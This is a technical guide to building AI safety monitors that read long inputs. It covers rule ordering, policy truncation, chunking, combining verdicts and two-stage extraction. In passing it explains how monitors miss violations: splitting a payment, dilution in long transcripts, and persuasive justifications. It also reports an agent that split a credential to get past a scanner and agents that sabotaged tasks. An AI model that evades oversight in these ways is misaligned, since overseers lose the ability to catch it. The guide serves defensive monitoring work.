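The reminders helped the monitors catch the obvious attacks. They didn't help them catch the disabled firewall when there were 300,000 tokens of harmless activity on each side of it. This may be because a reminder puts the instruction close to the command, which is enough when the command looks wrong by itself. But whether an agent may disable a firewall depends on the user's request, which may be far from the command.

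Frequent reminders also take up context. A 40-token reminder after each of 2,000 tool calls adds 80,000 tokens, or 16% of a 500,000-token transcript. An operator who mainly worries about blatant misuse may find that worthwhile. For subtle violations, the same tokens may be better used for reasoning.

### Putting the decisive clause first

Decisive-clause-first ordering puts the decisive clause and its exceptions at the start of the specification, followed by the other rules in order of importance. Two independent arguments support this ordering. One concerns software that shortens the text before the model receives it, and the other concerns how models treat the rules they receive.

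Placing the decisive clause first preserves it longest if the software cuts text from the end, but makes it the first thing lost if the software cuts from the beginning.

| Position of the decisive clause in the text being cut | Program cuts the end | Program cuts the beginning | Program removes the middle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Survives | Lost | Survives |
| Middle | Lost if the cut is long | Lost if the cut is long | Lost |
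| Last | Lost | Survives | Survives |
| First and last | One copy survives | One copy survives | Both survive |

If the rules precede the content and the program trims the whole prompt from the end, it removes part of the content and keeps every rule. The order of the rules affects which ones are cut when the specification comes last or when a program shortens the specification itself, for example to fit a policy field with a length limit. An operator who can't find out how the software trims text can repeat a decisive 150-token clause at both ends of the prompt, which adds 150 tokens.

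### Rules lost from the history, and pinned rules

Agent software often trims or summarizes a long session to keep it within the context window, which can remove a rule stored as an ordinary early message. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) measured this using recorded sessions from two agent frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands. The study placed a policy either in a protected part of the prompt, such as the system message, or in an early message of the history. It then varied the length of the history relative to the available space and checked whether the policy still reached the model.

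| Framework and method of shortening | Place of the policy | Policy intact when history fills half the space | When it fills all the space | When it is three times too long |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| AutoGen, token limit | History | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoGen, keeps beginning and end | History | 43% | 15% | 0% |
| AutoGen, message buffer | History | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| OpenHands, drops old messages | History | 100% | 0% | 0% |
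| OpenHands, summarizes | History | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoGen, token limit | System message | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenHands, drops old messages | Protected | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The policy was lost despite being near the beginning, even with the method that keeps the beginning and end. Summarizing instead left some text about the rule, but that text permitted more than the original. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a rule that allows an agent to delete files only if a particular check succeeds. A summary that tells the agent to clean up files "when appropriate" still looks like a rule but omits the required check.

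These figures come from a stress test and don't measure how often rules disappear in practice. In the original recordings, the history never filled more than 11.3% of the available space. The study tested agents' policies, but a monitor that follows a long session through the same kind of software could lose its specification in the same way.

The remedy is to pin the rules, which means including their exact text in every call and never letting the software trim or summarize it. Pinning can still fail if the rules themselves don't fit. In 48 test cases designed to overload the available space, software that pinned as much of the rules as would fit sent the model an incomplete set 25 times. When the software first checked that the complete set would fit, it stopped all 25 of those calls. Allowing more space for the rules instead still left 20 incomplete cases. A monitor's operator can run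 the same check by comparing the length of the assembled specification with the space reserved for it, and confirming that the decisive clause appears word for word in the final prompt.

Santos-Grueiro recorded no unsafe actions in 90 agent runs with five models, although the policy was missing or damaged in 20 of those runs. The agents' tool descriptions still hinted at what was allowed, and models can also fall back on their training. Losing the policy may affect monitors more. When *LPG* removed the whole policy from the prompts of three monitors, accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points and F1 dropped below 6%, because the models mostly answered "safe".

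### Whether models follow early rules better

The argument about model behavior is harder to settle. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 4,000 writing tasks, such as drafting a marketing email, with up to 20 constraints on format, wording and content. Two Llama models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 followed early constraints more reliably than later ones. The reverse was true for Mixtral, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer versions have since replaced the Claude and Gemini models, so even the direction of the effect may differ in current models.

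The measurements also confound a constraint's position with the length of its list. Only long lists have a sixteenth constraint, and nearly all the models did worse with more than 15 constraints. Some of the apparent preference for early constraints may therefore come from the difficulty of long lists. That difficulty can't explain the preference for later constraints, which it would tend to hide.

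*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) found no consistent relationship between an instruction's position and compliance. It tested five open models on 538 questions with up to ten instructions each, and the models generally followed instructions in the middle at least as well as those at either end. Purpura and colleagues tested three of the same models. The two results may be compatible, since Elder and colleagues used lists half as long, and individual models could have opposite preferences even if there is no pattern across models.

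Difficulty may matter more than position alone. In *Order Matters*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) ranked constraints by how often models failed them, then arranged seven at a time in different orders. Llama 3 8B satisfied 61% of the constraints when the hardest came first and 53% when the easiest did. The gap was about 5 points for Qwen2.5 7B. It reached about 25 points for the two Llama 3 models when the user added constraints one at a time over several messages. The gains in the single-message test were uneven, as compliance with rules about the language of the answer rose from 28% to 67%, while compliance with rules about its opening and closing words fell from 63% to 57%.

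This result supports putting the hardest rule first, which may not be the rule that decides the most important cases. A ban on publishing passwords may decide those cases and still be easy to apply, while a minor rule about satire may be very hard to apply. If a monitor already applies the decisive rule correctly, its operator might gain more by starting with a rule the monitor often gets wrong.

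*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) found no clear effect of an instruction's position on compliance. McMillan tested Claude Code, a coding agent that reads a file of project instructions at the start of each session. One instruction told it to begin every new or changed function with a particular comment. McMillan placed that line at five positions in a 250-line file and ran 50 sessions for each. Compliance was 67.7% at the top, between 63% and 64% at the three middle positions, and 61.8% at the bottom. These differences were small enough to be due to chance, but the experiment could rule out only effects larger than about 6 percentage points.

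Other factors mattered more in those sessions. Compliance ranged from 45% on one multi-function task to 73% on another. The odds of compliance also tended to fall as the agent worked, by an average of 5.6% for each further function. McMillan noticed this decline only during the analysis, and it varied greatly between tasks. If later work confirms it, distance from the rules may matter more than their order, and reminders or shorter inputs would be a more direct remedy.

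Order can also affect which of two conflicting texts a model follows. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave a small version of Google's Gemma 4 two short documents that recommended different answers to the same question. In all ten versions of the test, the model favored the first document on average across 13 pairs of answers. Moving an answer from second place to first multiplied its odds by about 1.4 to 5.9, depending on the wording. In a direct comparison, labels such as "official guideline" or "team update" had about four times as much influence as order.

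Rules in a specification shouldn't depend on such preferences. If a ban on threats conflicts with an exception for fiction, the specification should state which one wins, as OpenAI recommends for gpt-oss-safeguard. A written priority also still applies if the rules are later reordered.

### Tests of rule order in monitors

General studies of instruction-following apply only partly to monitoring, because a writing model has to satisfy all its constraints at once in the text it produces, while a monitor compares each rule with someone else's text and returns a verdict. *LPG* tested rule order in monitors directly by having four of them judge the same inputs with the policy list in its original order, reversed and shuffled.

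| Monitor | Accuracy, original order | Average accuracy, changed orders | Consistency of verdicts |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard, the monitor trained specifically to follow written policies, lost the most accuracy when the order changed. GuardReasoner improved, so the original order was not better for every model. Written reasoning made Qwen3-4B more consistent. The consistency figures don't subtract changes that would have occurred on a second run with the same order, so they may overstate the effect of reordering.

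Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, did make that correction. Their monitors read transcripts of AI agents and judged them safe or unsafe under a written policy. In one test, they moved the policy's exceptions from beside the rules they modify to a separate section at the front. Three people checked a large sample of the rewrites and confirmed that the meaning was the same. The researchers also ran the original prompt three times to measure how often verdicts changed when the prompt did not.

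| Monitor | Verdicts that changed on an identical rerun | Additional changes after moving the exceptions |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6.8% | 2.7 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 6.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 9.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 6.6 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points |

The four smaller models changed more verdicts than chance would explain, although GPT-5.4 Mini's overall result for rewrites with the same meaning was not statistically significant. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model tested, showed no changes beyond those expected by chance. Moving the exceptions also separated them from their rules, so either the order or the separation could have caused the changes. Either way, an operator using a small monitor has good reason to keep each exception beside its rule, even when moving the decisive clause to the front.

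When the policy described safe behavior before unsafe behavior, three of the four smaller models shifted toward "safe" verdicts. That rewrite also slightly changed the policy's default, so some of the shift may have been a reasonable response to the new wording. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Such details belong in the operator's records rather than in the prompt, where they may also prevent caching.

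The order of the possible labels can also affect accuracy. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' actions against an editable tree of policies. Reversing the order of the labels reduced the number of actions it classified correctly from 23 to 18 out of 24. Reversing the order of neighboring branches in the policy tree changed none of 200 predictions. The first test is small, but it is a reason to vary label order separately from rule order.

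Developers can also train monitors to depend less on order. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which covers image monitors, shuffles the policies and their identifiers during training so that the model can't learn shortcuts from fixed positions. *SingGuard* varies the numbering, titles and selection of rules for the same reason. An operator choosing between guard models can ask whether the developer did this, though testing the models on the operator's own rules gives better evidence.

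None of these experiments moved a single decisive rule from the top of a monitor's specification to the bottom and measured how often the monitor applied it. They show that order can change verdicts, but not that the first position is best. Truncation is therefore the stronger reason to put the decisive rule first, provided that the software doesn't cut text from the beginning.

### Testing the order on a particular monitor

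An operator can measure the effect of order by permuting the rules, holding the content fixed and counting the verdicts that change.

1. Collect several hundred inputs with known correct verdicts. Include the borderline cases already collected for each rule, especially for the decisive clause, and inputs as long as those the monitor will receive.
2. Run the specification twice in its present order. The share of verdicts that differ between the two runs is the noise.
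3. Prepare other orders: reversed, several at random, and versions with the decisive clause at the beginning, middle and end. Move each rule together with its exceptions. Give the rules names that don't depend on their position, and replace phrases such as "the rule above", so that the meaning stays the same.
4. Run each version on the same inputs with the same model, reasoning setting, answer format and threshold.
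5. Compare each version with one run of the original order. Count violations newly missed, violations newly caught, false alarms added and false alarms removed.

The effect of a new order is

excess changes = share of verdicts changed by the new order − share changed by an identical rerun.

Suppose that two identical runs disagree on 8 of 400 inputs, and that reversing the order of the rules changes 28 verdicts. That is 20 more than rerunning alone changes, or 5% of the inputs. The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. If 20 of the 28 changes are on violations, and 16 of those turn a correct flag into a miss while 4 do the reverse, the new order is probably worse. If both directions were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

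For the decisive clause, the most useful figure is recall on the inputs that it alone decides, measured with the clause in each of the three positions. If recall is similar in all three, the operator can choose the position that is safest from truncation. If the monitor does clearly better with the clause at the end, the operator can put it there or include it twice, and pin the whole specification. The best-scoring order needs a second test on fresh inputs, because luck alone will make the best of ten orders look better than it is.

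If many verdicts still depend on order, turning on reasoning or putting fewer rules in each call may help. The operator can also run the monitor with several orders and combine the results. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, studied models that score text against written criteria, and found that the order of both the criteria and the possible scores affected the results. Using a few random orders of the possible scores reduced the error for most models, but agreement with human scores improved mainly for the models with a strong bias. Running three orders triples the number of calls. The operator can limit the added computation by using the same three orders each time, so that the software can cache each one, and by reserving the extra calls for inputs near the threshold.

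## Splitting a long input into chunks

Splitting a long document into chunks lets the monitor read all of it, with less harmless text around any violation. The operator has to choose a chunk size, the overlap between neighboring chunks, and a rule for combining the chunk verdicts into one. These choices affect the cost and the false positive rate.

### Chunk size

A chunk should be no longer than the smaller of C, the capacity left after the rules and the answer, and E, the monitor's effective length. Much smaller chunks may look safer, since a violation would fill more of each one. Chen and colleagues tried four sizes on six guard models, and on inputs of 32,768 words the averages were:

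| Chunk size, in words | Chunks | F1 (out of 100) | False positive rate |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 64 | 512 | 76.1 | 75.5% |
| 128 | 256 | 77.4 | 57.7% |
| 256 | 128 | 78.1 | 45.4% |
| 512 | 64 | 77.5 | 34.9% |
| Whole input | 1 | 40.2 | about 16% |

Splitting nearly doubled F1 at every chunk size, and F1 varied little between sizes. The false positive rate varied a lot, but this barely affected F1 because 58% of the test inputs contained a violation. False positives would matter far more in ordinary traffic, where almost everything is harmless, so the best chunk length is usually the longest that still meets the recall target. The study didn't test chunks above 512 words, so an operator has to find that length with the effective-length test.

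Short inputs should not be split. At 256 words, F1 was 82.7 without splitting and slightly lower with any of the four chunk sizes.

### Overlap

If chunks don't overlap, a cut can split a violation. In the 42,000-token example, a cut splits a randomly placed 200-token violation about 2% of the time with six chunks, 5% with twelve and 20% with 42. The monitor may still recognize the violation from the larger piece, but it may not if the pieces only make sense together.

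Overlapping chunks prevent this for short passages. If neighboring chunks share o tokens, each chunk starts C − o tokens after the previous one, and the number of calls is

N = ceil((L − o)/(C − o)),

provided that o is less than C and the content is at least one chunk long.

Any passage of o tokens or fewer then lies entirely within at least one chunk, namely the last chunk that starts at or before the beginning of the passage. If there is a next chunk, it starts C − o tokens later and after the passage begins, so the passage begins less than C − o tokens into the earlier chunk. The passage is at most o tokens long, so it ends less than C tokens into that chunk and is contained in it. If there is no next chunk, this one runs to the end of the document and therefore contains the passage.

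An overlap of 500 tokens has these effects in the example:

| Specification | Content per call | Calls, no overlap | Calls, overlap of 500 | Input tokens, no overlap | Input tokens, overlap of 500 |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 500 | 7,000 | 6 | 7 | 45,000 | 48,500 |
| 4,000 | 3,500 | 12 | 14 | 90,000 | 104,500 |
| 6,500 | 1,000 | 42 | 83 | 315,000 | 622,500 |

A longer specification leaves room for only smaller chunks, so the same overlap adds proportionally more calls. Apart from rounding, overlap multiplies the number of calls by C/(C − o), where C is the chunk length and o is the overlap. A 500-token overlap is 7% of a chunk with the shortest specification and half of a chunk with the longest, where it doubles the number of calls.

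The overlap should be as long as the longest violation that the operator wants to fit in a single chunk, including any words needed to understand it. The violating passages collected for the effective-length test give a good estimate of that length. An overlap shorter than the violating passage still helps. With 3,500-token chunks, a 500-token overlap lowers the chance that no chunk contains all of an 800-token passage from about 21% to 9%.

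Overlap is common in practice. F5's *Prompt Injection*, the documentation for a tool that screens text sent to AI applications, describes overlapping chunks of 32 to 512 tokens, with 128 as the default. Ronchetti used windows of about 256 tokens with an overlap of 64 for one part of a guardrail. Neither source reports how many additional violations were caught because of the overlap.

Overlap between chunks gave little benefit in tests on other tasks. *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (2026) tested a system that searched documents for passages that answer a question, and found no measurable improvement from an overlap of 10% to 20%. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) added an overlap of 1,000 tokens to 16,000-token chunks on four tasks. One score fell from 0.63 to 0.54 and the other three hardly changed. Overlap may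 help a monitor more, because a cut can split the only violation in a document, while the answer to a question often appears in several places. But Chen and colleagues used no overlap and still recovered most of the lost F1. An operator whose rules leave little room for input can first try cutting between paragraphs, messages or an agent's steps, which requires no repeated text.

### Combining the verdicts

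The simplest rule is to flag the document if the monitor flags any chunk. Recording the highest chunk score and comparing it with the same threshold gives the same result, and lets the operator choose a different threshold for long documents later. DragonHPC's *dragon.ai.inference.prompt guard utils.PromptGuard*, which documents software for running Meta's Prompt Guard models on text of any length, specifies using the highest chunk score.

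Suppose that one of 42 chunks contains a violation and scores 0.95, that the other 41 score 0.05, and that the threshold is 0.5:

| Rule | Result | What it misses or gets wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flag if any chunk is flagged | Flagged | Misses harm that no single chunk shows; one false alarm flags the document |
| Highest score | 0.95, flagged | The same, unless the threshold changes with length |
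| Average of the two highest scores | 0.50, borderline | Weakens a violation confined to one chunk |
| Average of all scores | 0.07, passed | Misses short violations in long documents |
| At least two chunks above the threshold | Passed | Misses any violation confined to one chunk |

Averaging all the scores brings back the dilution that chunking was supposed to remove, just as it does in a probe.

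Requiring two flagged chunks before flagging a document reduces false alarms. If each of 42 chunks has a 1% false positive rate and the errors are independent, the share of harmless documents flagged falls from 34.4% to 6.6%. But the monitor then misses nearly every violation that fits in one chunk. If chunks overlap, one harmless phrase in the shared text can cause false alarms in two neighboring chunks, which the software should count as one.

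Averaging a few of the highest scores is a compromise that works when the signs of a violation recur. Ronchetti tested this on harmful and harmless prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, with scores taken every 256 tokens. A harmful prompt outscored a harmless one 82.8% of the time with the average of the two highest scores and 81.5% with the single highest. The difference is small, and the test favored averaging because the beginning, middle and end of the prompts were about equally informative, which usually made a second high score available. A long contract with a single violating paragraph would not provide a second high score.

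*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found the same dependence in a related task, detecting failed runs from a score for each step. Using the highest step score was best or tied for best on only three of 13 datasets. The average of the three highest scores did better on arithmetic problems, where a wrong answer slightly disturbed several steps, but the highest score still did well on agent tasks, where the run usually failed at one step. An operator looking for isolated violations, such as a leaked password, should therefore start with the highest score. For harassment that runs through a long conversation, the average of the few highest scores may work better.

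### How false alarms add up

If each chunk has a false positive rate p and the errors are independent, the share of harmless documents with at least one false alarm is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Solving for p gives the rate that each chunk must meet to keep the document's rate at P:

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/N).

| Chunks | Harmless documents flagged, at 1% per chunk | Rate per chunk needed for 1% per document |
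| ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 6 | 5.9% | 0.167% |
| 12 | 11.4% | 0.084% |
| 42 | 34.4% | 0.024% |
| 83 | 56.6% | 0.012% |

Long specifications therefore increase false alarms even when they don't change the verdict on any chunk. With the 500-token specification, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of chunks would flag about one harmless document in 17. With the 6,500-token specification, it would flag one in three, or more than half if the chunks overlap.

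A detection rate published for short inputs may not hold after splitting. Meta measured Llama Prompt Guard 2's recall at a 1% false positive rate per call, but the model needs 83 calls to read the example document. Keeping false alarms to 1% of such documents would require a much stricter threshold, at which the model would probably catch fewer attacks. The effective-length test should likewise use the rate per chunk as its false positive target. An operator may have to choose a chunk size, calculate N for the longest common documents, and then check whether recall is still high enough at the stricter threshold.

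Errors on chunks of the same document are rarely independent, because the chunks share a subject and a style. A security manual may cause false alarms in ten chunks and a cookbook in none. With 42 chunks and a 1% false-alarm rate, the average is still 0.42 false alarms per document, but they occur in fewer documents. If all the chunks of a document always received the same verdict, only 1% of harmless documents would be flagged. The formula assumes independence, so when errors are positively correlated, it overstates the share of harmless documents flagged, and a threshold based on it is stricter than necessary.

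In Chen and colleagues' measurements with 256-word chunks, the average false positive rate was 14.2% for one chunk, 20.8% for four and 45.4% for 128. If errors were independent, the one-chunk rate would imply 46% for four chunks and practically 100% for 128. Correlation explains only part of this gap. The average also combines guard models with very different error rates. In addition, the harmless test passage usually filled a small part of each long input, and the rest was the prescreened Wikipedia padding, so real documents could produce more false alarms than this test did.

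The rate of false flags also depends heavily on which model is the monitor. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested models that checked written reasoning for mistakes. Each model gave a verdict after every step, and a single flag was enough to reject the whole text. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly flagged about 82% of the correct texts, while Claude Fable 5 flagged about 3%.

Since the correlation is hard to predict, the operator should set the threshold using whole harmless documents. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) similarly defines false-alarm risk per sequence, as the probability that a safe sequence triggers an alarm at any step. The operator runs all the chunks of each document, records the document's highest score, and picks the threshold that only 1% of these highest scores exceed. This accounts for any correlation, so the operator doesn't need to estimate it.

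The threshold should also depend on the input's length. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested a detector that scores overlapping 15-word windows and keeps the highest score. At each of seven lengths, the test used 500 harmless emails and 500 containing an inserted attack. With a threshold low enough to catch every attack, the detector wrongly flagged 0.2% of 20-word emails, which have two windows each, and 29.6% of 2,000-word emails, which have 398. When the threshold was set separately for each length, high enough to avoid any false alarms in the test, the detector still caught at least 95% of the attacks. Most of the false alarms on long emails therefore came from lowering the threshold to catch the last few percent of attacks.

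A stronger monitor can also recheck the flagged chunks. At a 1% false positive rate, 42 chunks produce an average of 0.42 false alarms per harmless document, so the second check adds less than half a call on average. If it clears 95% of these false alarms, the false positive rate falls to 0.05% per chunk and about 2% per document, assuming independence. It will also wrongly clear some real violations. Kramár and colleagues did something similar with whole prompts, sending only those with uncertain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

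### Chunked Detection

Chen and colleagues turned chunking into a method called Chunked Detection, which splits the input into chunks of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words and flags the whole input if the monitor flags any chunk. They added a table that lists the best chunk size for each guard model, or no chunking, by input length and by whether the text is a prompt or a response. They filled in the table using 70% of the test passages and measured the results on the rest.

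In use, the monitor first judges the whole input, and an "unsafe" verdict is final. After a "safe" verdict, the software looks up the setting in the table and has the monitor judge the chunks if the table indicates splitting. The same procedure can use attention-head sharpening, which changes the model's attention instead of splitting the text.

| Guard model | F1, unchanged | F1, Chunked Detection | F1, sharpening | Average gain from chunking on five tests |
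| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Nemotron Guard V2 | 48.4 | 79.6 | 75.0 | +40.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.0 | 77.4 | 63.5 | +26.4 |
| Nemotron Guard V3 | 53.8 | 82.8 | 75.6 | +40.0 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 75.9 | 84.4 | 79.0 | +22.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict | 80.3 | 85.2 | 83.3 | +1.8 |
| PolyGuard | 80.8 | 82.8 | 82.1 | −0.1 |
| Average | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 | +21.8 |

The F1 scores are from the study's main benchmark, and the last column also includes four other tests of long inputs. Guard models that lost most of their recall on long text gained the most. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, which were already fairly robust, gained almost nothing across the five tests. An operator should therefore measure how much recall a model loses on long text before trying to fix it.

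The five-test averages need some care, partly because two of the tests contain only attacks and so don't penalize false alarms. On one of these two, chunking raised YuFeng-XGuard's recall from 10.6% to 100%, which accounts for most of its average gain. The initial recall was low mainly because the software couldn't interpret some of the answers. Chunking also raised average F1 with other kinds of padding, by 24 points for chat conversations, 17 for Chinese text and 12 for computer code.

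On the main benchmark, Chunked Detection raised the average false positive rate from 16.9% to 29.4%. The reported averages imply that recall rose from roughly 53% to 84%. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 inputs contained violations, chunking would catch about 30 more of them but raise over 1,200 more false alarms, or around 40 for each extra catch. Ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms than this benchmark, but the ratio shows why an operator can't choose a chunk size by F1 alone.

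Most of the benefit came from chunking itself. The best setting, used at every length, raised F1 on the main benchmark to 80.4. Varying the setting by length and type of text, and keeping the first "unsafe" verdict, added less than two points. An operator can start with one chunk size and add others only if tests show a clear gain.

Chunked Detection processed 1.44 times as many tokens as a single ordinary call at 256 words and 2.94 times as many at 32,768. Those figures depend on the short instructions that guard models use. A chunk of 256 words is about 340 tokens, so the 42,000-token document would need 124 calls. With the 6,500-token specification repeated in each call, the total would be about 848,000 input tokens, more than 17 times as many as one call in a window large enough for the whole document. Chunks this small suit monitors whose rules are in the weights or in a very short prompt.

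### Sharpening attention instead

Attention-head sharpening leaves the text whole and makes selected attention heads put more weight on the tokens they already weight most. Chen and colleagues chose heads that consistently gave more attention per token to violating passages than to padding. Before one of these heads converts its raw scores into attention weights, the method divides the scores by a number τ (tau) between 0 and 1, which widens the differences between them.

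If a head gives a violating token r times the weight of a padding token, sharpening changes that ratio to r^(1/τ). In the earlier example, a 100-token violation with r = 20 received 17% of the head's attention among 10,000 tokens of padding. With τ = 0.5, the ratio becomes 400 and the share rises to 80%. With 100,000 tokens of padding, the share rises from 2% to 29%. The calculation assumes that every padding token has the same score. In real text, sharpening also increases the attention on any harmless phrase that the head scores highly.

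Sharpening recovered less of the lost F1 than chunking did, especially on the longest inputs. At 32,768 words, the best fixed sharpening setting reached an average F1 of 56.2, compared with 78.1 for the best chunk size. But it raised the false positive rate on the main benchmark to only 21.9% and processed 1.48 to 1.76 times as many tokens as a single ordinary call.

Sharpening, like a probe, requires access to the model's internal computations, while chunking works with almost any monitor, including one the operator can reach only through a company's interface. But sharpening keeps the whole input in view, which could help when chunking would split a violation across chunks. Chen and colleagues' main benchmark didn't test this advantage because it placed each violation in a single passage.

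## Catching violations spread across a long input

Chunked reading fails when no single chunk contains the violation. Suppose a company lets an AI agent spend up to $500 a month on office supplies without approval, and the agent breaks the rule by making six payments of $90 in one month, for a total of $540. If the transcript splits into three chunks with two payments each, the monitor sees $180 at a time and correctly answers "safe" three times. Those verdicts can't reveal the overspending however they are combined, because they don't include amounts. Lowering the threshold for flagging a chunk doesn't help either, because each chunk looks just like one from a month in which the agent spent only $180.

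Other violations depend on passages that are far apart. A payment to Olivia looks harmless unless the monitor also has the user's request to pay the logistics lead and a file from elsewhere in the transcript that lists Jake in that role. Judging each chunk separately can also cause false alarms, when the user's permission is in one chunk and the unusual action is in another.

Real agents have produced violations of this kind. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that got a login credential past a scanner by splitting it into two parts. After this and other incidents, the company paused internal use of the model and, before restoring access, added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has examined it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new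 safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It published no detection rates, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier actions, so the replay is only weak evidence of how much such a monitor catches.

When a rule requires only arithmetic and the log records amounts in fixed fields, ordinary software can add up the payments. A language model is needed when the facts are in free text or the rule depends on what the user meant.

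### Extracting facts before judging them

A two-stage monitor uses two calls. The first reads the content and lists the relevant facts, such as the date, recipient and amount of every payment. The second applies the rules to that list. In the spending example, the second call receives six lines instead of the transcript, so the total is easy to check.

*Paranoid Monitors*, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, compared this design with a single reading of the whole transcript. The transcripts came from SHADE-Arena, a collection of tests for agent monitors. In the task, an agent reads a user's emails to find out what she owes her friends, then pays them. The researchers inserted four types of violation:

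| Violation | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong recipient | The agent pays an address that differs by one letter from the one the user gave |
| Wrong person for a role | The user asks the agent to pay the logistics lead, who is Jake, and it pays Olivia |
| Split payment | The agent makes three payments of $3,100 instead of one forbidden payment of $9,500 |
| Broken restriction | The user allows spending only on the resort, and the agent uses the dining funds |

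Harmless email and file searches lengthened the transcripts, which fell into six length ranges, the longest above 50,000 tokens. The violation was at the beginning, in the middle or at the end, and each violating transcript had a harmless twin. Seven Claude models from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 generations scored the transcripts from 1 (not suspicious) to 5. The main measure was the suspicion gap:

gap = average score of violating transcripts − average score of harmless transcripts.

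When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each transcript in one pass, its gap shrank as the transcripts grew and was close to zero above 50,000 tokens. The decline was sharpest for wrong recipients and split payments, while the gap for the other two types of violation was low at every length. With the two-stage method, the gap stayed above 1.5 for most types even in the longest transcripts.

The one-pass monitors tended to score long harmless transcripts above violating ones. *Paranoid Monitors* attributes this to overload, with models defaulting to suspicion when they lose track of the facts, but it didn't test that explanation directly. Most of the guard models that Chen and colleagues tested drifted toward "safe" instead, so an operator can't assume that a monitor will fail in a particular direction on long inputs.

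The two-stage method improved the detection of broken restrictions for all seven models, but its other results were less consistent. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the more complex violations. One-pass monitors often refused to judge split payments, apparently mistaking the task for a request to help with money laundering. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused every time on transcripts of up to 40,000 tokens and at least 80% of the time on longer ones. A neutral request to extract entries from a log avoided the refusals, but the second call sometimes gave the resulting list a low score.

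The second call may have had little basis for flagging a plain list of three transfers, because its prompt included a general scale of suspicion but no limit on payments. An operator should include the full rule in the second call, with any limits and exceptions.

The comparison also gave the two-stage method an advantage. The one-pass monitor looked for anything a user would find concerning, while each extraction prompt named a specific check. Three of the four extraction prompts also asked for a pass-or-fail verdict, so the first call was already judging. Some of the improvement may have come from asking a more precise question. The researchers didn't test a one-pass monitor with the same question, which would have shown how much. They also told the extractor that the transcripts were synthetic, which may have reduced refusals and wouldn't be true in real use.

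The size of the gap doesn't determine recall, either. If half the violating transcripts score 4 and everything else scores 1, the gap is 1.5, but a threshold of 3 catches only half the violations.

Extraction can also save context, because the long rules and the long content no longer have to share a call. With an 8,000-token window and a 6,500-token specification, the monitor in the earlier example needed 42 calls and 315,000 input tokens to read a 42,000-token document. If 500 tokens of instructions are enough for extraction, six calls can read the document, and a seventh can apply the full specification to their combined notes. With 1,000 tokens of notes, which is all the last call has room for, the total input is

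42,000 + 6 × 500 + 6,500 + 1,000 = 52,500 tokens.

Each of the six calls can then contribute only about 166 tokens of notes. Whether a fact matters can depend on later chunks, so an extractor that sees only one chunk has to record every payment and every statement about who holds which job, including those that look harmless. *Paranoid Monitors* gave its extractor the whole transcript at once, so its results don't show how well this chunked version would work.

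### Giving the judge selected excerpts

Extract-and-evaluate monitoring is a similar method in which one model passes quotations to another. The first model reads the agent's written reasoning and actions, considers whether they look suspicious, and picks out supporting excerpts. The second model scores the agent's behavior using only those excerpts and a description of the task. Researchers compared this method with monitors that read everything, only the reasoning, or only the actions, in tests covering personal assistance, machine-learning work and programming.

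Monitors did better with filtered text than with the full transcript in seven of eight combinations of monitor and test. The choice of what to remove mattered, since monitors that saw only the actions did worst in five of the eight combinations and best in none. The largest gains came in the programming test. At a false positive rate of 1%, a two-stage monitor built on GPT-4.1 mini caught 16.8 percentage points more sabotage than the best alternative. Using the stronger GPT-4.1 for the second stage raised the gain to 31.5 points. The added cost was modest because the stronger model read only the excerpts.

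These gains probably had less to do with length than with the agents' persuasive explanations. The programming tasks took a single step, and the agents often explained their sabotage openly. Monitors given the whole explanation tended to conclude that the user had asked for the sabotage, even though their input also included the user's instructions. A few excerpts made the mismatch with those instructions easier to detect.

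The extractor can also be misled by the agent's justification. In the SHADE-Arena tests, it often accepted that justification and left out the most incriminating passages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed best when given the full transcript, and stronger monitors gained less from the method. The researchers don't yet recommend it for practical use. Their transcripts were between 1,000 and 40,000 tokens long.

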